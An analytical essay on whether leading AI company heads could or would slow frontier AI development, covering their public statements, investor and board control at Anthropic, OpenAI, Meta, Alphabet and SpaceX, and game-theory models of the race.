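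Jay Barmann thought Zuckerberg had a simpler motive. He wrote for the local news site SFist that Meta is trying to catch up with its competitors and that Zuckerberg does not want anything to get in the way (*You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, 2026).

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, took Zuckerberg's side. Nvidia supplies most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, so Huang is not one of the company heads Russell describes. Speaking at Dreamforce on the same day as Amodei, he said a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He called the choice between speed and safety a false one and said no new laws were needed.

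### Microsoft

Microsoft's leaders fall somewhere between the two camps. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said that AI is "not worth pursuing" unless it helps humanity and stays under human control. According to ABC News, he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. But he had reservations about who would be in charge. "This cannot be controlled by a handful of entities," he wrote, and he wanted many countries and fields, including universities, to have a say.

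Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely but criticised Anthropic for treating its models too much like people, which he thinks makes the risks worse. Around the start of December he told Axios that "there is no path forward without regulation". He therefore agrees with Russell that governments need to regulate AI, but he didn't say in that remark how fast he thinks AI should advance.

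### China

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has given the clearest answer to the American appeals from the head of a large Chinese company. Reporters asked him about them on 17 September at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they "could also feel the risks". The Chinese technology site IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发”* (2026) adds that he thought they might then feel the same way as the leading American companies. He also said developers have to balance progress against risk.

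Xu was saying that Chinese companies are too far behind to notice the danger, not that the danger doesn't exist. That is an odd reason to go faster, but it means he could still change his mind. Huawei is also China's main domestic supplier of equipment for training AI, so it has an interest in the race much like Nvidia's.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is closer to the kind of executive Russell was talking about, because his company builds leading models. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reported in July that he put China six to 18 months behind the United States, mainly because it lacks computing power. He was apparently speaking to investors, and China Money Network's *DeepSeek Pauses Funding Round After Viral Comments on US-China AI Competition* (2026) noted that Bloomberg had not confirmed that the leaked remarks were authentic. The remarks are about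 catching up, and a web search finds no public statement from him about slowing down.

Other senior figures in China have rejected the idea. Kanchwala reported on 3 December that Gao Wen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Both are advisers and academics, so their views are better evidence of Chinese policy than of what company heads privately want.

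Russell said "the main AI companies", and he may have meant only the American and British ones. If he also meant the Chinese ones, almost no public evidence supports his claim.

### Why executives might say these things

Fear is the simplest explanation for the September appeals, which came straight after a series of alarming incidents. Amodei's essay specified which incidents had worried him. Others think the executives want publicity, rules that favour their own companies, or a way to avoid harsher rules. An executive can have several of these motives at once.

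Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is frightened but does not trust him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, which he would not say of Altman or Musk. But he thought Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Anthropic went ahead with it in November. Altman had said in an interview released on 12 September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Altman did better than Amodei by Karpf's test, although OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

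Karpf also thought that each of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. He pointed out that supervisors work inside banks because governments require it. He expected evaluators without that backing to end up like the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to expose the fraud at Enron, or to leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they were supposed to check. His larger complaint, that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, was not quite fair even in September, when Amodei called on governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. By 30 November Amodei was asking for laws that would let the government block the training or release of a model. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, in a passage that VandeHei and Allen quote.

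The warnings could be publicity, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Amodei mentions in his September essay that people have accused Anthropic of hype. But the warnings are risky as advertising because they give arguments to people who want to ban the product, and few companies advertise by asking for government power to keep their products off the market.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, suspects regulatory capture, meaning rules that come to serve the companies they govern. On 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

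The dare is a good test only if a company accepts it. An executive who slowed down alone and lost ground would be hard to accuse of seeking an advantage. Sacks would take a refusal as proof of bad faith, but a sincere executive might also refuse for fear of being overtaken, which is the position Russell describes.

In his November essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by several weeks. This did not persuade Sacks, who called the essay's legislative plan obvious regulatory capture because audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and the makers of small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen give the usual reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially when anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. That is a reason to have some rules for small models, but it does not show that the same rules make sense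 for a start-up and for Anthropic, so Sacks has a case on that point. In the November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission.

*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, similarly concluded that the American executives wanted to preserve their market dominance, since their companies were still adding computing power, building new models and preparing to sell shares. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its description of the companies' behaviour is accurate. The companies would also behave this way if their executives sincerely wanted to slow down but were trapped in the race.

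Berkowitz also suggested that the industry might avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms by publicly putting safety ahead of growth. Congressional elections were 51 days away. Legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep it in session so they could act on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Pacing would look attractive to a company head who feared such measures. This explanation fits the September appeals better than the November ones. By 30 November the elections were over and Congress had passed no new law, yet Amodei and Altman repeated their appeals, and Amodei's was stricter than before.

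Commercial interest explains much of the pattern, but not all of it. Anthropic wanted a slower race when it was ahead of competitors such as Meta, which did not want one. Nvidia and Huawei benefit from the race because they sell the equipment. Altman's position is harder to explain this way, because Karpf describes Anthropic as beating OpenAI at its own game, and a company in second place has good reason to keep racing.

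Executives' behaviour would help to distinguish their motives. An executive who wanted protection from small competitors would oppose exempting them, as well as any limit that bound the most advanced company first. One who was mainly afraid would accept a rule that hit his own company hardest. One who wanted to head off a harsher law would lose interest once the threat had passed, and his lobbyists would take a milder line with legislators than he took in public. Publicity is harder to rule out as a motive, but a company that only wanted attention would have no reason to delay its best models or publish its own embarrassing failures.

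To find out whether an executive wishes to stop, someone would have to offer him a halt that all his rivals had accepted and that inspectors could verify, and see whether he took it. Hassabis has said he thinks he would support a pause on those terms. Amodei would probably refuse, judging by the reasons he has given.

### The public record, person by person

| Person | Date (2026) | What he said | Aim | Condition |
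|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | 20 January | "I wish we had five to 10 years" | Slower progress | An enforceable agreement with foreign rivals, or no chip sales to China |
| Amodei | 12 September | "We must slow the pace" | Pace | Other companies and governments join; the slowdown stays within the US lead over China |
| Amodei | 30 November | Stopping or pausing is "infeasible and undesirable" | Pace; against a pause or a stop | Would stop if he no longer thought AI could be safe |
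| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January | "I think so", when asked about a pause | Pause | Every company and country joins |
| Hassabis | 12 September | "The direction is correct" | Pace | Details still to settle |
| Altman, OpenAI | 12 September | "We need to pace the frontier" | Pace | None in the post |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | 12 September | "Dario is right" | Pace, by endorsement | None given |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | 15 September | Each company can "take its own actions" | Against a coordinated slowdown | Each company decides for itself |
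| Nadella, Microsoft | September | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | Pace | Control must not rest with a few companies |
| Suleyman, Microsoft AI | About 1 December | "No path forward without regulation" | Regulation; no view on speed | None given |
| Huang, Nvidia (supplier) | 15 September | "Run as fast as they can" | Against slowing down | A company should pause if its product is unsafe |
| Xu, Huawei (mainly a supplier) | 17 September | Chinese developers "may need to speed up" | Faster progress in China | Balance progress against risk |
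| Liang, DeepSeek | July | Unconfirmed remarks about computing power | No known statement on slowing down | None |

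## Whether investors could remove a chief executive who stopped

Outside investors do not have the votes to dismiss the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX. Russell says company heads cannot stop because their investors would fire them, and that reason is wrong if he meant it literally. But Anthropic and OpenAI need a great deal of money from investors, so a chief executive who stopped could keep the job and the company could still run out of cash.

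### How shareholders get rid of a chief executive

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him. At a company with one vote per share, investors who together hold more than half the shares can replace the board, and the new board can replace the chief executive. Investors rarely need to replace the board, because directors who expect to lose such a vote usually dismiss the chief executive first.

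Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so Satya Nadella could lose his job if enough investors turned against him. Nvidia was in the same position under Jensen Huang, a co-founder who had run the company for three decades but owned only a few per cent of the shares. He had lost the job by November 2026. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) attributes his fall to his private life, which has nothing to do with the pace of AI, but his case shows that commercial success will not protect a founder who lacks the votes.

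Many founders of technology companies avoid this risk by issuing two or more classes of shares and keeping the class with the most votes. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

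### Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. According to its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic's board has seven seats, and two special shares largely determine who fills them.

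The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds one of the company's two special shares, which lets the trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything else, including the remaining three directors. Neither share pays its holder anything. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out these terms.

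Public shareholders share the other 49.9 per cent of the votes, however many shares they buy. Even if they all voted to replace a director, the founders could outvote them. In a passage Lichtenberg quotes from the filing, Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, two of its largest backers, hold shares that ordinarily carry no vote.

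The trust's appointees could still dismiss Dario Amodei if they agreed, because four directors make a majority. But the trustees have no money at stake and have a duty to the company's mission, so they have less reason than an investor to punish him for stopping. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that choosing five people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

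Amodei could also lose the support of his co-founders. Unless most of them agree on how to vote their special share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, who then decide the outcome. A proposal to stop developing AI might well divide the founders, but even then public shareholders would gain control of only three board seats. The founders' share also disappears if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it hard for investors to replace a board quickly.

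Investors had slightly more power in February 2026, when Russell spoke, because Anthropic had not yet created the founders' share. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), just before the share offering, common shareholders elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, while investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected the other four directors, but one of its seats was empty. That left six directors, so Razavi could have had the deciding vote. If only the trust's three appointees had voted to remove Amodei, the vote would have been tied, and as chief executive he would have broken the tie, unless conflict-of-interest rules had kept him out of it. If Razavi had joined them, they would have won. Investors might therefore have been able to dismiss him, but only with the help of directors they had not chosen.

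Investors may also have been able to abolish the trust, since Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of them could do so. One academic paper treats this power as the main difference from OpenAI's arrangement. The trust agreement is private, so outsiders cannot check how large the majority must be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, concluded that the founders can now overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This shifts the power to override the trustees from outside investors towards the people who run the company.

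### OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26 per cent of the business but can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent when the restructuring closed and had no comparable right. Investors who own most of OpenAI therefore cannot replace the board that employs Altman.

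The foundation also has a safety and security committee that can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI accepted this in a memorandum with California's attorney general. The power covers releases, so the company could presumably keep training models it was not allowed to release. Stokel-Walker notes that Altman or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether a model is safe enough.

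The foundation has legal control, but it also has an interest in profit. Many of its directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and its 26 per cent stake would lose much of its value if OpenAI stopped. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the overlap between the two boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and the researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote.

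### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg owns roughly 13 per cent of Meta but had about 61 per cent of the votes in 2025, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. He could elect the whole board by himself. If he decided to stop developing AI, other shareholders could sue him or sell their shares, but they could not vote him out. He has some of the strongest protection from investors of any AI chief executive, but he also shows the least sign of wanting to stop, having publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown.

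Elon Musk is in a similar position. His AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX. Before SpaceX merged with xAI and listed on the stock market in 2026, he held about 42 per cent of its equity and 79 per cent of its votes. Those deals will have changed the figures, but he still controls the company. Musk has endorsed Amodei's call for slower development, and no investor could dismiss him for acting on it.

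Alphabet, the parent of Google and Google DeepMind, is different because its controlling shareholders do not run it. Its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have together held about 51 per cent of the votes in recent years. If Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, stopped and they objected, they could elect directors who would dismiss him. Russell's reason therefore does apply to Pichai, but the investors who could remove him are two men who have known him for twenty years.

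As chief executive of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis ran a division of Alphabet and answered to Pichai, who could have replaced him without consulting shareholders. Mustafa Suleyman answers to Nadella in the same way at Microsoft. A division head who wished to stop would have to convince a boss before worrying about investors, and the boss could give the work to someone else.

| Company | Who controls the board | Voting power | Who could dismiss the chief executive for stopping |
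|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven seats); co-founders (three) | Co-founders 50.1%; public shareholders 49.9% in general votes | A board majority, most likely the trust's appointees |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Foundation appoints every director with 26% of the equity | The foundation's chosen directors |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 51% together | Directors whom Page and Brin elect |
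| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (2025) | Nobody, without Zuckerberg's consent |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | About 79% before the 2026 merger and listing | Nobody, without Musk's consent |

### OpenAI in November 2023

The formal power to appoint directors can give less control than it appears to. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote on the decision. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied the computers it ran on, but Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

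Four days later OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Stokel-Walker attributes the reversal to an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion, might have collapsed without him.

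The staff probably mattered most. Investors could complain, threaten to sue or withhold future funding, but none of that would have left OpenAI without employees within a week. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable by offering them jobs and the computing power to continue the same work. The board had complete formal control over OpenAI but very little control over the staff and computing power that made the company valuable.

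Altman's return gives Russell some support, because people with no right to choose the chief executive decided who it would be. But they restored a chief executive rather than removing one, and Altman had not proposed to stop anything. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to his dismissal. Nobody knows whether the same employees would have rebelled against Altman if he had wanted to halt research. Some might have followed him out of loyalty, and others might have left for a company that was still developing AI.

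The directors could also have refused to take Altman back, kept their seats and run what was left of the company. A threat of mass resignations is almost impossible to resist for a board trying to preserve a company, but it is much weaker against a board that wants the company to stop, because the departures would bring that about. In this case, though, the work would have continued at Microsoft.

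### Money and computing power

Anthropic's accounts show why investors can matter even when they cannot vote. By late October 2026 the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. On 19 November it went public in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in total. Roughly $79 billion of that went to Anthropic before fees, and the rest went to existing shareholders who were selling. With the cash it already had, the company then held something like $210 billion.

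Anthropic has promised to spend far more. Ortutay reports that it had signed leases and other deals committing it to spend about $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure over the coming years, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion in October. A few days later, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gave $895.4 billion, based on the amended filing.

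The $210 billion would cover the next year's commitments about three times over, but less than a quarter of the total. Anthropic must earn, borrow or raise the remaining $690 billion or so. Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, according to Rijo. At that rate, the remainder equals about ten years of revenue, even if none of it went to salaries. Revenue has been growing fast, so Anthropic may need much less than ten years, but its investors are betting that the growth will continue.

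A company that stopped training new models would still owe the money under these contracts. It would have to pay from sales of its existing models or find someone else to take over the computers. Finding someone might be possible while computing power is scarce, but it would be much harder if other companies stopped at the same time, because they would all be trying to get rid of their computers too.

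Anthropic has also told investors, on Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, that its core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In September, Amodei had given recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow down. A chief executive who abandoned the plan would have to explain to shareholders why he had used it to sell them shares.

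Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they still have influence because both also sell it computing power. If they objected to a decision, they could renegotiate prices, offer less capacity or decline to invest again. Google also has an interest as a competitor. Microsoft had similar influence over OpenAI in 2023, and its offer to hire the staff proved more useful to it than a board seat would have been.

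Alphabet and Meta are better protected because they earn large profits from advertising and can pay for much of their AI work themselves. But in October, KSL's site carried a report that Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for its AI expansion. Zuckerberg would still control the company, though the buyers would presumably expect him to spend the proceeds on AI.

### Staff and directors' duties

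AI employees can leave and take valuable knowledge with them. A group of senior people left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. A chief executive who stopped would be asking researchers to give up the work they came to do, probably while rivals offered them more money to continue it.

The share offering makes leaving easier for some of Anthropic's staff. Ortutay notes that they can begin to sell vested shares, which will make many of them millionaires. While their wealth was locked up in a private company, they had a strong reason to stay on good terms with it. Those who keep their shares would still lose money if a decision to stop lowered the price.

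Not all staff would object to a slowdown. Martin reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, echoed Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A chief executive who kept racing might lose people like him. OpenAI's staff had extraordinary power in 2023 because nearly all of them wanted the same thing. A decision to stop would more likely split a company's employees, leaving each group with less power.

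Directors' legal duties are a smaller obstacle than Russell's remarks about investors might suggest. American courts generally don't second-guess directors' business decisions, provided the directors inform themselves and have no conflict of interest. A director could defend a pause as a way to avoid ruinous lawsuits or a disaster that would destroy the company. Arguing that shareholders' money does not matter would be riskier. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled that the people who controlled Craigslist could not openly run an ordinary for-profit company against its shareholders' financial interests.

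Anthropic and OpenAI have more freedom to stop because they are public benefit corporations. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes how this form allows directors to weigh the public mission alongside shareholders' returns. Directors must still consider shareholders' interests, and could not use the mission to justify ignoring them. But a board that stopped for documented safety reasons would have a good defence, and at either company it could also cite a purpose that investors had accepted when they bought their shares.

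### Going public, or waiting

Investors can react faster when a company is publicly listed. Its share price can fall within minutes of an announcement, whereas shareholders in a private company may have to wait months to sell. AI stocks fell in the week after the September appeals for slower development. Martin, writing that week, thought the prospect of such a reaction gave executives a strong incentive to keep going even if they sincerely wanted to slow down.

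A falling share price cannot force Amodei out, but it means the company must give up a larger stake for each dollar it raises by selling new shares. It also makes pay in shares less attractive to staff and reduces Amodei's own wealth. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would still leave about $4 billion. The executives are among the largest investors in their own companies, though Russell described investors as people who might punish them.

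Buyers knew Amodei's views when the shares went on sale. He had called for slower development two months earlier, and the company's S-1 filing contained warnings about catastrophic risk. They still pushed the price up 17 per cent on the first day, to $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion (ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)). This suggests that investors will tolerate talk of slowing down. They may also have doubted that it would cost them anything. Mowshowitz took the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own.

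In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, citing safety work and calling it an "ill-advised moment" to go public, according to Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. Investors had been expecting a listing at a valuation of more than a trillion dollars, and Altman kept his job after postponing it.

His decision shows that a chief executive can disappoint investors for a time, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to one who stopped, because OpenAI carried on training models and could still raise money privately. By November it was planning to list in 2027. The company may come under pressure to loosen the foundation's control before then. A critic of its structure told Fortune in June that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change their agreement if the structure made it difficult to list at a good price.

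### What remains of the investor argument

Russell has a stronger argument in the other pressure he described to Bartlett in December, that people move their money elsewhere when a company falls behind. They can do this without a vote. It would work against Amodei or Altman, whose companies depend on raising more capital, and less well against Zuckerberg or Pichai, whose companies have large profits from other businesses. It would also take time, because Anthropic has more than $200 billion in hand and could survive a pause of several months. Amodei announced a shorter delay in November and kept his job.

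ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, and the voting arrangements support this. But Anthropic could not stop permanently and also meet $900 billion of commitments unless its existing models kept selling for years, which is unlikely if competitors keep releasing better ones. Investors would not need to fire Amodei, because they could decline to buy the next round of shares, which would leave him in charge of a company that could no longer afford to compete.

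## Why stopping alone may not stop the race

If one frontier AI company stopped, the others would probably carry on, so its chief executive would give up a great deal with little effect on the race. Bove added this reason in Fortune, and it is a better one than the threat from investors. How far it excuses chief executives for continuing depends on what they want. If they would all rather stop together than race, mistrust is keeping them in the race, and believable assurances that the others would also stop might end it. Assurances would not work if each of them would rather win, and somebody would have to enforce a stop.

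### Two games

The argument is that a company that stopped alone would lose its position without averting the danger, because its rivals would keep building and reach the same systems nearly as soon. Game theorists study choices like this, where each person's result depends on what others choose, by writing down how good every possible outcome is for each person.

Take two companies, A and B, that can each stop or race. The numbers below measure how much each chief executive likes an outcome, counting money, pride, safety and anything else he cares about. A's number comes first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing whatever the other does:

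| Prisoner's dilemma | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's chief executive reasons that if B stops, he gets 5 by racing and 4 by stopping. If B races, he gets 2 by racing and 0 by stopping. So he races, B's chief executive does the same, and they get 2 each when they could have had 4 each if both had stopped.

In an assurance game, each wants to hold back if the other does, and races only for fear that the other will:

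| Assurance game | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing against a rival who has stopped is now worth 3 instead of 5, because the chief executive would rather see the danger gone than win. The other payoffs stay the same. A should now stop if B stops, but still race if B races. Although both companies would prefer to stop together, they can therefore get stuck racing, because neither gains by stopping alone.

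A chief executive who sincerely wants to stop if the others do is in an assurance game. AFP, as printed in The Jakarta Post, describes executives in this position, who want to disarm but cannot do it alone.

The two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, nobody has a reason to race once he is confident that the others will stop, so credible assurance may be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise achieves nothing, because a chief executive who believes his rival's promise to stop still does better by racing, so a penalty is needed. With these numbers, a penalty worth more than 1 for racing would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and one worth more than 2 would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival did.

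The company heads' public statements don't all fit the assurance game. Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if everyone joined, which seems to fit. Amodei's statements also seem to fit if "stop" in the table means "slow down", but he has called a real stop undesirable, so the table's number for both stopping may be too high for him. Zuckerberg has rejected a coordinated slowdown altogether.

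A conditional offer suits the assurance game well because the company making it loses very little if the others refuse. Anthropic has made something like one. According to Fudan University, an Anthropic report proposed that the leading laboratories coordinate to slow down or pause the training of frontier models, under strict limitations. This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement in November that pausing was undesirable, unless he changed his mind or had only a short pause in mind.

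### How confident a chief executive would have to be

Wanting to stop is not enough, even in the assurance game. Suppose A's chief executive thinks the chance that B will stop is p. If he stops, he can expect 4p, since he gets 4 when B stops and nothing when B races. If he races, he can expect 3p + 2(1 − p). Stopping pays when

4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which works out as p > 2/3. At even odds stopping is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so a man who honestly wanted to stop would race.

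Anthropic has at least four rivals: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. If each decides independently, and just one racing on would cancel the benefit of stopping, Amodei would need a better than two-thirds chance that all four stop. Each would therefore have to be about 90 per cent likely to stop (0.9⁴ is about 0.66). If each were 80 per cent likely, the chance that all four stopped would be only 41 per cent. If Zuckerberg were only 10 per cent likely to stop, the chance would be just under 10 per cent, even if the other three were each 99 per cent likely.

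In practice the four would not decide independently, because a frightening accident or a new law would move them all at once. If they were certain to act alike, Amodei would need only two-thirds confidence in the group. A joint public commitment is therefore worth more than the same four promises made separately in private.

The threshold also depends on how much a company loses by stopping while others race. The table gives that outcome a value of 0, which fits a company that ends its research permanently. A company that pauses for two months and starts again if its rivals have kept going loses less. If the outcome is worth 1.5 instead of 0, stopping is the better choice whenever the chance that all the rivals join in is above one third. With four rivals, each need only be about 76 per cent likely to do so. A pause is therefore easier to begin than a permanent stop, provided the company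 can keep its staff and computers during it.

The tables also assume that both companies would gain equally from stopping, which is doubtful. Karpf pointed out that the company calling for pacing is currently winning. A halt would keep the leader in first place and a fourth-place company in fourth. If mutual restraint were worth 2.5 to a company that is behind, and all other payoffs in the assurance game stayed the same, that company would race whatever the leader did. The leader, knowing this, would race too. Both would end up with 2, which is worse for each of them than stopping together.

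Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors' positions in a race affect how safely they act. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which paired participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their first choices also predicted their later ones, and their appetite for risk explained less than the state of the race did. The results about position come from exploratory analyses, and the experiment did not reproduce the stakes of running a company with a trillion-dollar valuation. Still, the results broadly match the public stances of Anthropic, which leads, and Meta,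 which is trying to catch up. OpenAI fits less well, since Altman has also called for pacing.

### Hockey players without helmets

The closest precedent for the situation Russell describes comes from ice hockey. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with a 1969 *Newsweek* story about Teddy Green of the Bruins, who had suffered a brain injury when a stick struck him. Players still would not wear helmets. One unnamed player called this foolish but said he went without "because the other guys don't". He added, "If the league made us do it, though, we'd all wear them".

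With "government" in place of "league", this is nearly word for word what Russell says he hears from chief executives. Schelling also noted that another player, Don Awrey, told the magazine after seeing Green that he was going to start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said. But Schelling wrote that anyone who watched Boston's games on television knew Awrey did not wear one.

The best-known detail, that the players vote for a helmet rule, comes from a 2005 column in the Taipei Times and does not appear in the opening story. The column reported that hockey players left to themselves invariably skate without helmets but almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret ballots. It connects the puzzle with Schelling's 1978 book, *Micromotives and Macrobehavior*. A secret ballot is much better evidence than a remark to a reporter, because the voter has nobody to impress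 and his vote may bind him. Nobody has polled the heads of AI companies by secret ballot.

*Newsweek* gave several reasons why hockey players didn't wear helmets. Many players thought a helmet would make them less effective. If going without one did give a player an edge over opponents who wore one, hockey was a prisoner's dilemma. Others feared ridicule, which would disappear once everybody wore a helmet, so for them it was closer to an assurance game. A rule requiring helmets has a great advantage over an exchange of promises because it solves the problem in both cases, so the league does not have to find out which game its players are in.

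Schelling thought a rule could also change what a choice means to other people. Wearing a helmet by choice may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, a chief executive who stops by choice may look to investors and staff as if he has lost his nerve or his company has fallen behind, but he would have nothing to explain if the law required him to stop.

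He then extended the prisoner's dilemma to large groups and asked how many members must hold back for those members to end up better off than if nobody had. Sometimes a few are enough, as when a small group of shipowners pays for a lighthouse and still gains, even though many others use the light for free. But if enough ships hunt whales without limit, the whalers who hold back gain nothing from it, however many they are. AI is like the lighthouse if each company that leaves the race makes it a little less dangerous for everyone, and like whaling if one careless company can cause the whole catastrophe.

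Schelling distinguished these cases from those in which people only need to switch together. In the latter, once enough people have switched, the rest want to follow, and communication alone may be enough because nobody has a reason to make the wrong choice. One of his examples was carrying a visible weapon, which a person may want to do only if everyone else does. He asked in a footnote whether nations with nuclear weapons might be in the same position. He noted that if people can conceal their weapons, nobody knows how many others are armed, so reliable checks could help even where a ban was impossible. Training an AI model is easier to conceal than wearing a helmet, so verification is very important to any deal between companies.

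The comparison with hockey is weakest on authority, because a league can bind all its players but no existing body can bind every AI company in both the United States and China. A player without a helmet also mainly endangers himself. If Russell is right about the danger, a racing company endangers everyone else too, so its chief executive has less reason to hold back than the hockey player did.

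### "Racing to the Precipice"

Most decisions at an AI company fall between stopping and racing, and concern how much care to take during development. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modelled that choice years before the current race between AI companies began.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work, it causes a catastrophe. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40 per cent chance of success and a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe.

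Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 minus their "enmity", e, which measures how much they mind losing. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who builds the AI, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

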